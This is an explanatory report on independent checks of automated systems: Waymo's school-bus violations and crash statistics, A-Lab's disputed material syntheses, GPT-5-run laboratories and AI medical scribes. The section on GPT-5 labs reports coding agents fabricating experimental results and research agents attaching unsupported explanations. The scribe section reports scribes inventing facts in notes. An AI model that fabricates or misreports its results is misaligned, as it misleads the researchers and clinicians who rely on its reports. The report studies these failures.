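On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a new inquiry into whether the repair had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. The fix may still have helped, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months beforehand and incidents have had much longer to accumulate since. NHTSA has kept its total count confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA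 Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate a rate.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Anyone with access to the citation records of the school districts' police could check this claim. The period includes the summer vacation, when few school buses run.

The published counts don't match. The district had recorded 19 passes by 20 November 2025. Waymo linked 12 citations to the software fault, the last on 14 November, while NHTSA's 2026 filing lists eight citations from the district. Some passes may not have led to a citation yet, and others may have had a cause other than the software fault. Reconciling the three lists would require matching incidents by date and location.

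### Why this check was cheap

The district had installed the cameras to ticket human drivers. It first fitted them in 2016, according to NewsNation. In 2024 it put systems from the company BusPatrol on all 519 buses, according to School Transportation News. Software flags a possible violation and sends the footage to BusPatrol, whose staff discard the clips that don't seem to show one. District police review the rest and mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner.

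All of this was in place before Waymo's cars began passing buses illegally, so the district didn't have to buy a sensor, get access to Waymo's systems or persuade the company to cooperate. Because Waymo owns its cars, the citations went to the company responsible for the driving. If a camera recorded a privately owned car with automated driving features, the citation would not show whether a person or the software had been driving.

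The cameras record only passes of the district's own buses, so they can't show how Waymo's cars behave in a city without such a program. The check also took time. The district learned of three more passes between 18 and 20 November, at least four days after they happened, since the latest pass on its list was on 14 November. The delay was longer earlier in the school year, when the buses were already filming but nobody was looking for a pattern among Waymo's cars.

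### Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers

By mid-January the district had issued more than 7,000 citations for the school year, 24 of them to Waymo. Human drivers committed more than 99 percent of the recorded violations, but they also did nearly all the driving.

Harris (2026) tried to correct for this by dividing by the number of vehicles. Greater Austin has 2.1 million vehicles, of which about one in 263 had illegally passed a bus. Waymo had just over 100 cars and 25 violations, or about one for every four cars. By this measure Waymo was about 65 times worse, but the comparison is unfair to Waymo. A robotaxi may drive all day in the city center, whereas many of the area's vehicles are parked most of the day or never go near one of the district's buses.

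A fair comparison would count opportunities to break the law:

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{illegal passes}}{\text{encounters with a bus that has its stop arm out}}$$

In November the district put Waymo's average at 1.5 violations a week. That is a violation rate of 1 percent if the cars met 150 stopped buses a week in Austin, but 0.1 percent if they met 1,500. The human rate should also be calculated per stopped bus encountered, ideally on similar roads and at similar times of day, because a bus on a narrow street is harder to pass than one on a road with four or five lanes.

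NHTSA asked Waymo for half of this information, the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Waymo has said publicly that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country, according to Carrier Management (2026). That figure is not specific to Austin, and it could include times when a car drove behind a moving bus. Waymo has also claimed that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses, but outsiders can't tell whether this is true without both denominators.

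The bus cameras could supply an independent estimate if someone also counted the cars that stopped. Staff could review a random sample of bus stops instead of every recording, as long as the sample contained enough Waymo cars.

Pickford also noted that about 98 percent of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, while Waymo received 24. This comparison also needs care, because a whole fleet meets far more buses than most individual drivers do. But Waymo's cars share their software, so a citation to one car is a warning about all of them, and the district could reasonably expect the company to respond as one driver would.

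### What the video could not explain

The pass on 12 January shows how little a camera can reveal about causes. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 in the morning. Three cars then passed the bus in the next lane. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person advising the cars from Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. People were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus.

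The bus's footage would show a driverless car stopping and then driving on too early, whether the cause was the software fault behind the recall or an assistant's mistake. With the software fault, the car wrongly decided that it was blocking the bus, while in the other case it asked a person and got a wrong answer. New driving software might fix the first problem but not the second, which may call for better training, a clearer picture for the assistant or a rule that the car must wait whatever the assistant says.

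The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstated what the NTSB had found. The NTSB reported that the assistant wrongly answered "No", but it had not determined the probable cause, or explained why the assistant gave that answer or why the car needed to ask. The safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*), which would put it between early 2027 and early 2028.

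Investigators can't establish causes without records that only the operator has. NHTSA asked Waymo for the cars' video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation to 30 seconds after it, footage of any remote assistance, the paths the software had planned and an explanation of each decision. Waymo writes or stores all of this. The bus footage still limits what the company can plausibly claim, because any explanation has to be consistent with the car moving while the stop arm was out.

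### Cruise and the video that regulators did not have

Regulators had no footage of their own of a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The car's cameras recorded this, and Cruise controlled the recording. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it footage that ended at the first stop, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired to investigate concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The firm also concluded that the employees had not mentioned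 the dragging. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report about the crash to influence a federal investigation.

The Cruise video was probably a better recording of the event than a bus camera would have made, but officials could see only what the company managed, or chose, to show them. In Austin, by contrast, the police already had the bus footage when they wrote to Waymo. A regulator could get some of the same protection by requiring the full recording to go automatically to an outside archive after every serious crash.

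### Insurance claims

An illegal pass may leave no record unless a camera is there. A crash often leaves several, because the people involved have reasons to call the police or claim on insurance. Researchers use these records to compare crash rates per mile:

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{Waymo crashes} \,/\, \text{Waymo miles}}{\text{human crashes} \,/\, \text{human miles}}$$

An early comparison of this kind used liability claims, in which people seek payment from a driver or the driver's insurer for damage or injury. In 2024, researchers from Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, compared Waymo's claims over 25 million driverless miles with a human benchmark based on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. They found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. *Waymo's safety record marks a turning point for autonomous vehicles*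 (2026) repeats these figures.

Claims are useful evidence because the person who files one usually has no reason to protect Waymo. But the injury figure rested on only two claims, where the benchmark predicted 26. If claims arrive at random, a true average anywhere from 0.2 to 7.2 could easily produce two claims, so the real reduction could have been anywhere from 72 to 99 percent. Liability claims also leave out minor damage that nobody claims for, and crashes that were clearly the other driver's fault may lead to no claim against Waymo.

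### Crashes in police reports

Waymo now publishes a larger comparison, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company reports 82 percent fewer crashes with an injury than the human benchmark, 82 percent fewer in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death.

Waymo's crash figures are based on reports it must file with NHTSA. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and official estimates of miles driven, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Comparing total crashes would be unfair to Waymo, because it must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage, however slight. In 41 percent of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. The company therefore focuses on injuries and airbag deployments, which are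 easier to identify in both sets of records.

People also fail to report many crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human benchmark to account for this, using a national estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. The corrected benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. If Waymo made the correction in the usual way, by dividing by 0.68, the uncorrected benchmark was about 2.56, and Waymo's rate is 74 percent below that, rather than 82 percent below the corrected one. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons don't use this correction.

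Waymo also supplies the mileage figures, but a modest error in them would make little difference. The gap in injury crashes would disappear only if the company had overstated its mileage by a factor of more than five.

The serious-injury figure is more sensitive to missing cases. Waymo requests police reports only for crashes that it reported as serious or fatal, then counts those in which the police also recorded a serious injury or death. If Waymo reported an injury as moderate but the police recorded it as serious, the crash would be missing from Waymo's count, although a similar crash between human drivers would be in the benchmark. Waymo's count was about 3, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Ten missed cases would lower the reduction from 95 to about 78 percent. There is no evidence that Waymo missed ten, but an outside researcher could check by starting with police reports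 that name a Waymo car and looking for the company's filing on each one. The same search would test whether Waymo had reported every crash.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published its own analysis in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged that 22 percent were serious enough for a typical person to report to the police. Of that 22 percent, 64 crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, which had traveled about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent below the human rate. Human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance.

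| Comparison | Record of Waymo's crashes | Waymo's miles | Human benchmark | Who did the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo and Swiss Re | Liability claims | Waymo | Insurance claims | Waymo and Swiss Re |
| Waymo, through June 2026 | Waymo's filings, plus police reports on serious injuries | Waymo | Police reports | Waymo |
| IIHS | Company crash reports, sorted by IIHS | Waymo | Police reports | IIHS |

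The IIHS result is good evidence that Waymo did not get its favorable numbers just by choosing a convenient method. It is a less independent check on the underlying facts, because IIHS also relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions that companies wrote. IIHS has called for a standard national system for reporting automated cars' crashes and miles.

Both analyses leave out freeways, where 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes occur. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that robotaxis also often travel empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. This makes injury rates look better but has less effect on a count of all police-reportable crashes. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports crash rates 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was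 small. Waymo's newer figures for Austin, from 21 million miles, show 84 percent fewer injury crashes. Those figures cover a later period and a different kind of crash, so the two Austin results don't contradict each other.

When FOX 7 Austin asked about the school buses in January, Waymo replied that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers. That may well be right, but passing a stopped bus without hitting anyone doesn't affect a crash rate, so a fleet could do it every day and keep the same record until a car hit a child. Waymo reported no collisions from the software fault, and the NTSB found none on 12 January.

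## Automated laboratories and the test of what was made

A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders such as metal oxides and phosphates. Chemists disagreed about what it had made even though it published its measurements. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. They have since lowered the count to 36 of 57. Another group of chemists concluded that the lab had made three, none of them new.

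### How A-Lab worked

The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures. The researchers used a screening program to pick compounds that should be stable and that the main catalog of measured crystals, the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, did not list. For each target the lab then ran a loop:

1. A model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes, based on similar known materials. A second model proposed the temperature.
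2. Robots weighed and mixed the ingredients, heated them for four hours and ground the product into a powder.
3. An instrument measured the powder by X-ray diffraction, which took eight minutes.
4. A neural network identified the compounds in the powder, and another program checked the result.
5. If the target made up no more than half of the product, a planning program chose new ingredients or another temperature.

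*X-ray diffraction* works because the atoms in a crystal lie in regularly spaced layers. X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce each other only at certain angles, given by

$$n\lambda = 2d\sin\theta,$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $d$ is the distance between layers, $\theta$ is the angle between the beam and the layers, and $n$ is a whole number. The instrument records a row of peaks. Their positions depend on the distances between layers, and their heights depend on which atoms the layers contain. A mixture produces the peaks of all its compounds, often overlapping.

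To interpret the peaks, chemists use *Rietveld refinement*. A program calculates the pattern that a proposed mixture would produce, then adjusts the proposal until the calculated intensities $\hat{y}_i$ are as close as possible to the measured ones $y_i$. The usual measure of misfit is

$$R_{wp} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i y_i^2}},$$

where the weights $w_i$ give precise readings more influence, as in the calculation that grid operators use. A low value means that the proposed mixture fits well, but a different mixture might fit just as well. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026) notes that this number can mislead in both directions, so experts also look at the plotted pattern before accepting a fit.

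### Objections to the fits and to the novelty

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined 43 compounds, the original 41 and two that A-Lab's researchers had obtained by regrinding and reheating samples by hand. A-Lab's team had classed 36 of these as successes and seven as partial successes, in which the target was less than half of the product by weight. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 successes:

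| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit was too poor to show what the powder contained | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit differed from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted ordered arrangement, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound itself was already known | 3 |

The third problem is easiest to see in Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds finished by hand. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate, fixed positions. In a well-known family of mixed oxides, the same two metals share their positions at random. If the metals are ordered, neighboring layers differ and the pattern repeats every 4.20 angstroms (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a meter). With X-rays of 1.54 angstroms, this should produce a peak at

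$$2\theta = 2\arcsin\left(\frac{1.54}{2 \times 4.20}\right) \approx 21.1^\circ.$$

If the metals are mixed at random, the layers are alike on average and their reflections cancel at that angle. The measured pattern has no peak there.

The spacing also gives the composition. It is 4.214 angstroms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, and it changes almost linearly between them. A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, so nickel made up about (4.214 − 4.203)/(4.214 − 4.172), or 26 percent, of the metal atoms, close to the recipe's 25 percent. The powder therefore had the intended composition, but its atoms lacked the predicted arrangement.

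Other cases were less subtle. A-Lab's fit for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ left several strong peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with two unreacted ingredients and two known compounds. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees, so they could not have recorded the peak at 9.3 degrees that would distinguish the predicted crystal from a known one.

Leeman and colleagues concluded that the lab had made three of its 58 targets as predicted, and that other chemists had already reported all three. They reconstructed the diffraction data from published plots and did not call their own fits definitive. For many compounds, they showed that known materials could explain the pattern, which removes the evidence for the target without proving that the target was absent. Sometimes the pattern can't settle the question. X-rays scatter from electrons, and a tin atom has 50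 electrons while an antimony atom has 51, so swapping the two elements barely changes the peaks.

### The correction

According to Leeman and colleagues, A-Lab's team soon conceded that the lab's work fell short of human standards, but maintained that it "offers a rapid way to prove that a substance can be made". In January 2026 the team published a correction. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They then reanalyzed the other 40 reported successes by hand, upheld 36 and called four inconclusive from diffraction alone. (These 36 are not the same set as the 36 in the table.)

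They also wrote that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's original title was *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, and the correction replaced "novel" with "inorganic". The PubMed Central copy still has a one-line summary crediting the lab with 41 novel compounds.

In the reanalysis, the team tested each target by looking for known compounds that could explain the peaks in the pattern and comparing their fit with the target's. In all 36 cases, they found a satisfactory fit only when they included the target. Outside reviewers assessed this work for *Nature*, but nobody made new samples or took new measurements for it.

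Much of the remaining gap between 36 and three comes from the definition of success. The corrected paper counts a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered, as long as the composition and basic crystal structure are right, so it still lists Mg₃NiO₄ as a success. Leeman and colleagues reject this rule because disorder can change a material's magnetic and electrical properties. The corrected count is more useful for judging whether A-Lab can produce a given composition in roughly the right structure, while the objections are more useful for judging whether the database's predicted crystals exist.

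### What would make the verdict independent

The diffraction pattern was a physical measurement, and the planning program could not add a peak to it. The conclusion that a synthesis had succeeded came from the lab's own analysis software, so it was a self-report, like Luna's descriptions of what the shop's cameras showed. The neural network could identify only compounds in its training set, which contained the target in its predicted, ordered form. Repeating the synthesis would not have exposed this kind of mistake, because a second batch of disordered powder would produce the same peaks and the software would probably give it the same label.

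An outside expert can refit the data without a new experiment. Later A-Lab projects have brought people back into the analysis. *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,035 reactions that the lab carried out between pairs of ingredients. Software fitted the 1,351 diffraction scans, and researchers redid the fits they judged wrong. Two experts then scored each scan independently, and a third settled disagreements. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), experts also overrule the software when they disagree with it. Expert review makes the verdict independent of the software, though an expert from another institution would have less stake in the result.

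Elemental analysis measures which elements a sample contains and in what proportions. It could help with CaNi(PO₃)₄, whose predicted diffraction pattern is almost identical to that of a known nickel phosphate without calcium. But the robots put calcium in the crucible, so a test of the whole powder would find calcium whether or not any had entered the crystal. The chemist needs a nearly pure sample or a way to measure individual grains. Neutron diffraction can help determine whether the metal atoms are ordered, because it can distinguish some metals that are hard to tell apart with X-rays. Leeman and colleagues cite earlier work that used it to locate nickel and zinc atoms in a related phosphate.

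A second laboratory that follows the recipe with its own ingredients, furnace and analysis can also catch contamination or a badly calibrated furnace. No outside replication of A-Lab's 36 compounds has settled the dispute, but another group has tested similar predictions. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) reports attempts to make 34 candidates from three databases, including the Materials Project. Three formed the predicted ordered structure and had not been reported before. These were different compounds, made by melting metals together in an electric arc, so the result is weak evidence about A-Lab's success rate, but it suggests that the problem with predicted order extends beyond one lab. The paper also notes that a generative AI model proposed a material chemists had already made, in disordered form, in 1971.

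### Two laboratories run with GPT-5

In the original A-Lab, specialized programs chose the experiments. A newer version, A-Lab GPSS, gives that job to agents based on GPT-5. The lab operates inside a sealed, nitrogen-filled box because its materials react with air. Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, used it to look for lithium compounds that conduct ions well enough to be useful in solid-state batteries. Over 53 days in late 2025, the lab made 352 samples, of which the agents proposed 263.

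Robots made the powders, while people sealed the samples for diffraction and loaded the diffractometer. The researchers also had each powder pressed into a pellet and measured its conductivity twice. The second reading can expose a noisy measurement, but an error in weighing or heating the powder would affect both readings.

A sample counted as a success if it conducted well and at least 80 percent of it had the desired spinel crystal structure. Successes rose from one of the agents' first 75 samples (1.33 percent) to four of their last 75 (5.33 percent). If five successes were split at random between two groups of 75, the later group would get at least four of them about 18 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence that the agents improved. None of the 77 samples from the initial, human-designed stage succeeded, but those included random compositions and tests of the equipment. A better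 control group would have been samples chosen by people or a simple algorithm and made alongside the agents' samples.

The agents did design some useful controls. Adding indium to an iron compound more than doubled its conductivity. To test whether the cause was the lower lithium content or an undetected impurity containing indium, one agent proposed a sample with the same lithium content and no indium. That sample had a higher conductivity than the one with indium (0.043 versus 0.027 millisiemens per centimeter), so the improvement did not require indium.

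Fei and colleagues did not measure how often the agents misreported results. The agents had little opportunity to alter the measurements, because software uploaded the instrument readings to a database and calculated the conductivities. However, a language model wrote a short note on each experiment for later agents to read, and those notes are self-reports. The errors they describe came from the analysis software. The researchers revised 13 conductivity values during the campaign. When they reinspected every diffraction pattern afterward, they found that the software had missed some impurities and attributed some single peaks to several compounds.

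Agents in purely computational research have a worse record. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80 percent of the cases inspected. Those agents often run the experiment and write up the result themselves, with no separate instrument to measure it.

The agents' explanations were harder to check than their data. The agents often attributed differences in conductivity to the ordering of metal atoms, the same property at issue in the A-Lab dispute, and the lab had no instrument that could test this. As *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) puts it, an agent can obtain a real measurement and attach an unsupported explanation, and "nothing in the physical loop catches that gap". In one promising family of samples, 15 to 30 percent of the powder was a second compound already known to conduct well. An agent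 flagged this impurity as a possible cause of the high conductivity. Repeated attempts to remove the impurity while keeping the high conductivity failed, which suggests that the agent was right and the spinel accounted for less of the conductivity than it had appeared to.

The second laboratory belongs to Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that worked with OpenAI. GPT-5 designed and analyzed experiments in *cell-free protein synthesis*, which makes proteins with the machinery of cells but no living cells. Ginkgo's automated equipment mixed the ingredients and measured the fluorescence of a green protein, according to R&D World. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab* reported that, after more than 36,000 reactions, the cost per gram was 40 percent lower than with the previous best method and the amount of protein per liter was 27 percent higher.

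Fluorescence is easier to interpret than a diffraction pattern, since a brighter sample generally contains more of the glowing protein. The measurement also came from Ginkgo's equipment, not from GPT-5. But the cost claim also depends on ingredient prices and on a fair comparison with the earlier recipe, ideally in repeated samples on the same plates, because brightness can vary between plates and batches of cell extract. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Buntz (2026) also cautions against crediting AI alone with the gains. An outside lab could test the result without repeating all 36,000 reactions. It could run the old and new recipes side by side, then measure the protein with a method that doesn't rely on fluorescence.

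### What each check costs

The times below are for one powder sample. Those for refitting and elemental analysis are rough estimates.

| Check | What it can expose | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Second diffraction scan | A badly prepared sample or a noisy reading | 8 minutes, plus handling |
| Refit by an outside expert | A wrong interpretation of the peaks | Hours |
| Elemental analysis | Missing elements or wrong proportions | Hours |
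| Repeat synthesis in the same lab | A one-off error in weighing or heating | One or two days |
| Replication in a second lab | Errors that the first lab makes every time | Weeks to months |

Heating accounts for most of the time in a repeat synthesis. A cycle in A-Lab GPSS takes 21 hours on average, although each furnace holds up to six samples. The estimate for a second lab assumes that chemists work by hand. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the group behind A-Lab, told Popular Science that making a new material sometimes takes two weeks and sometimes fails after six months (*Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*). An existing recipe should shorten the search, but the second lab may still have to adapt it to different equipment.

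Replicating all 36 compounds one after another, at two weeks each, would take 72 weeks. A small random sample could have detected a problem as widespread as the one Leeman and colleagues described. If 24 of the 36 compounds lack the predicted order, there is a 97 percent chance that three chosen at random include at least one of them, according to the formula for sampling drums at a nuclear plant.

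The second lab would need a measurement that can distinguish order from disorder, or it would repeat the original mistake. Three replications would also probably miss a rare error. If only one of the 36 compounds were wrong, the chance of including it among the three would be 8 percent.

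## Medical notes and advice, where little independent record survives

Nobody can repeat a medical consultation to check the record of it, whereas a chemist who doubts what A-Lab made can measure the powder again. An *AI scribe* listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note, which the clinician checks and signs. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of surveyed US clinicians who used AI for documentation or billing codes rose from 21 to 28 percent, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) from GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

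An AI scribe's draft note is a self-report. The audio is an independent record of what people said, provided the scribe can't edit it, but the transcript usually isn't independent, because the scribe's own software writes it. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) compared four scribes' transcripts with professional ones and found an average of 13.9 significant errors per consultation. About a fifth of these had carried over into the note, and anyone checking the note against the scribe's transcript would miss them.

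Audio has gaps too. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) uses the term "beyond-transcript" for statements that a therapist bases on watching and handling the patient, on measurements or on the chart. Video would cover some of these. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe with a camera left out only 10 of 2,160 details from simulated medication histories. But video of a consultation is even more sensitive than audio.

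### How long the recording lasts

Companies and health systems keep these records for very different periods:

- EverHealth deletes the audio as soon as the clinician finalizes the note.
- Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system that uses a scribe called Abridge, says it stores recordings for no longer than 14 days, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026).
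- Heidi's *Healthcare data storage and retention* offers organizations a choice of 1 to 90 days, after which the company irreversibly deletes transcripts and notes.
- Commure's *Data retention policy* sets six years for audio and transcripts, even if the clinician deletes them from the account sooner.

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows organizations to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. If an organization follows this default, nobody can later use the recording to check the clinician's approval.

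Rules on who may listen also vary. Commure gives authorized staff access to deleted sessions for legal and audit purposes. In England, patients can request a copy while the recording exists, and the request pauses deletion. Kaiser clinicians tried and failed to find out who had access to the recordings, according to American Community Media interviews published by The Markup. Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists* reports that Abridge's privacy policy lets it use conversations to develop products after removing identifying details, though Kaiser says Abridge doesn't train its AI models on Kaiser patients' data.

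Healthcare providers have good reasons to delete recordings. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) highlights data minimization, the principle of keeping no more personal data than necessary. Details from a therapy session could harm a patient in a custody case, a job application or a security clearance. Patient information can also leak, as it did in 2024 when an unapproved transcription tool at an Ontario hospital recorded patient information at a meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. But GAO notes that hospitals may be unable to assess a scribe's accuracy independently if the tool doesn't store recordings and transcripts.

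### What comparisons with recordings found

Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulated consultations, because researchers can keep the recordings. Anderson and colleagues played 14 of them to five scribes between December 2024 and February 2025, and graded the notes against lists of key facts. On average, the scribes omitted or misreported 26.3 percent of these facts. Omissions made up about three-quarters of the errors, and an average of three errors per consultation could have caused moderate to severe harm. In the worst case, the doctor had ordered immediate hospital admission and antibiotics for a patient with sepsis. The free scribe wrote that the doctor would consider admission and would start antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection.

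*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of three commercial scribes, using 142 recorded or scripted consultations and 565 notes, most of them from August 2026. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for errors. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each reported error, and a third model settled disagreements. In 177 notes (31.3 percent), at least one error was not refuted. Two scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In another case, a scribe recorded an aspirin allergy when the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible.

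The researchers rated 476 of 617 surviving findings as critical, meaning they could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. That proportion is high partly because earlier steps had filtered out minor errors, and some findings were duplicates. The products also had no patient records, which might have kept them from inventing names and dates. Without those errors, the rate falls to 24.8 percent.

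The reviewer's strictness mattered even more. On a sample of 115 notes, the strict procedure found errors in 27.8 percent. When the researchers told Claude Opus 5 to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing, the figure rose to 96.5 percent. Two clinicians reviewed 13 possible errors that the strict procedure had rejected and judged all of them genuine. This suggests that 31.3 percent is a low estimate, although the clinicians accepted nearly everything they saw.

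The table adds two more studies. In the first, a vendor-affiliated study cited by Fox and colleagues, 50 doctors labeled 12,999 sentences. The second, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), asked physicians at the University of California, Davis to rate 356 drafts from their own real visits in 2024.

| Study | Compared with | Invented | Omitted |
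|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, four commercial scribes | Key facts from the recording | 0.9–1.9% of facts (includes other false statements) | 13.3–18.7% of facts |
| The 50 doctors | Transcripts | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Fox and colleagues | Transcripts | 29.3% of findings | 15.4% of notes |
| Taylor and colleagues | The physician's memory | 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes |

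These rates conflict less than they appear to. If 1.47 percent of sentences contain an invention and the errors are independent, the share of 30-sentence notes with at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{30} \approx 36\%.$$

The real share would be lower if inventions cluster in a few bad notes.

Buyers could ask vendors for such tests, but a poorly designed test can let inaccurate scribes through. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the province gave vendors two simulated recordings and had medical professionals assess the notes. Of the 20 scribes it approved, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, 9 invented content, and 17 missed key details about mental health in at least one test. Accuracy counted for only 4 percent of the score, and a vendor could score zero on it and still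 be approved. The vendors also produced the notes themselves, out of the evaluators' sight, so they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

This evidence doesn't show that AI scribes write worse notes than doctors. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report that all 98 clinician-written notes they audited had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript. Direct comparisons of AI and human notes have had mixed results. According to UW Medicine, human notes scored higher than notes from 11 AI scribes in all five test cases. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes for 18 real appointments scored slightly higher than human notes overall but slightly lower on accuracy.

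### Why a signature is a weaker check

Regulators rely heavily on clinicians to catch these errors. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a review of official guidance, identifies the clinician's verification as the central safeguard. Unlike an AI judge reading an agent's transcript, the clinician was present at the visit. But a clinician who signs the note without replaying the audio is checking it against memory, possibly after seeing several more patients. The UC Davis physicians typically rated their drafts about four hours after the visit.

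Doctors who check a scribe's note from memory should catch inventions more easily than omissions. A doctor who sees an invented penicillin allergy may realize that nobody mentioned one, but if the scribe leaves out a real allergy, nothing on the screen prompts the doctor to remember it.

The best evidence on review comes from a related task, replying to patients' messages. The PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that physicians sent between 35 and 45 percent of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. These physicians had the patient's message in front of them, so they depended less on memory than a doctor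 signing a note does.

Other results are more encouraging. *For the record*, a 2026 review, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft deleted the mention of the splint, but the least experienced left it in.

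Editing rates are weak evidence of how carefully doctors check AI-drafted notes. At UC Davis, physicians left 14.9 percent of 960 notes unchanged, but they found nothing wrong with 68 percent of the notes they rated, so many unchanged notes may have been fine. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British family doctors who use AI scribes, 16 percent said they correct a tenth of the documents or fewer, which could be because the drafts are good or because the doctors read them quickly.

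The evidence that people are worse at catching omissions is also weaker than the argument from memory suggests. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Some omissions are trivial. In the discharge study, 58 percent of the notes physicians wrote by hand left out the same items as the AI drafts. Nobody in these studies compared signed notes from ordinary visits with recordings, so the share of omissions that remain in signed notes is unknown.

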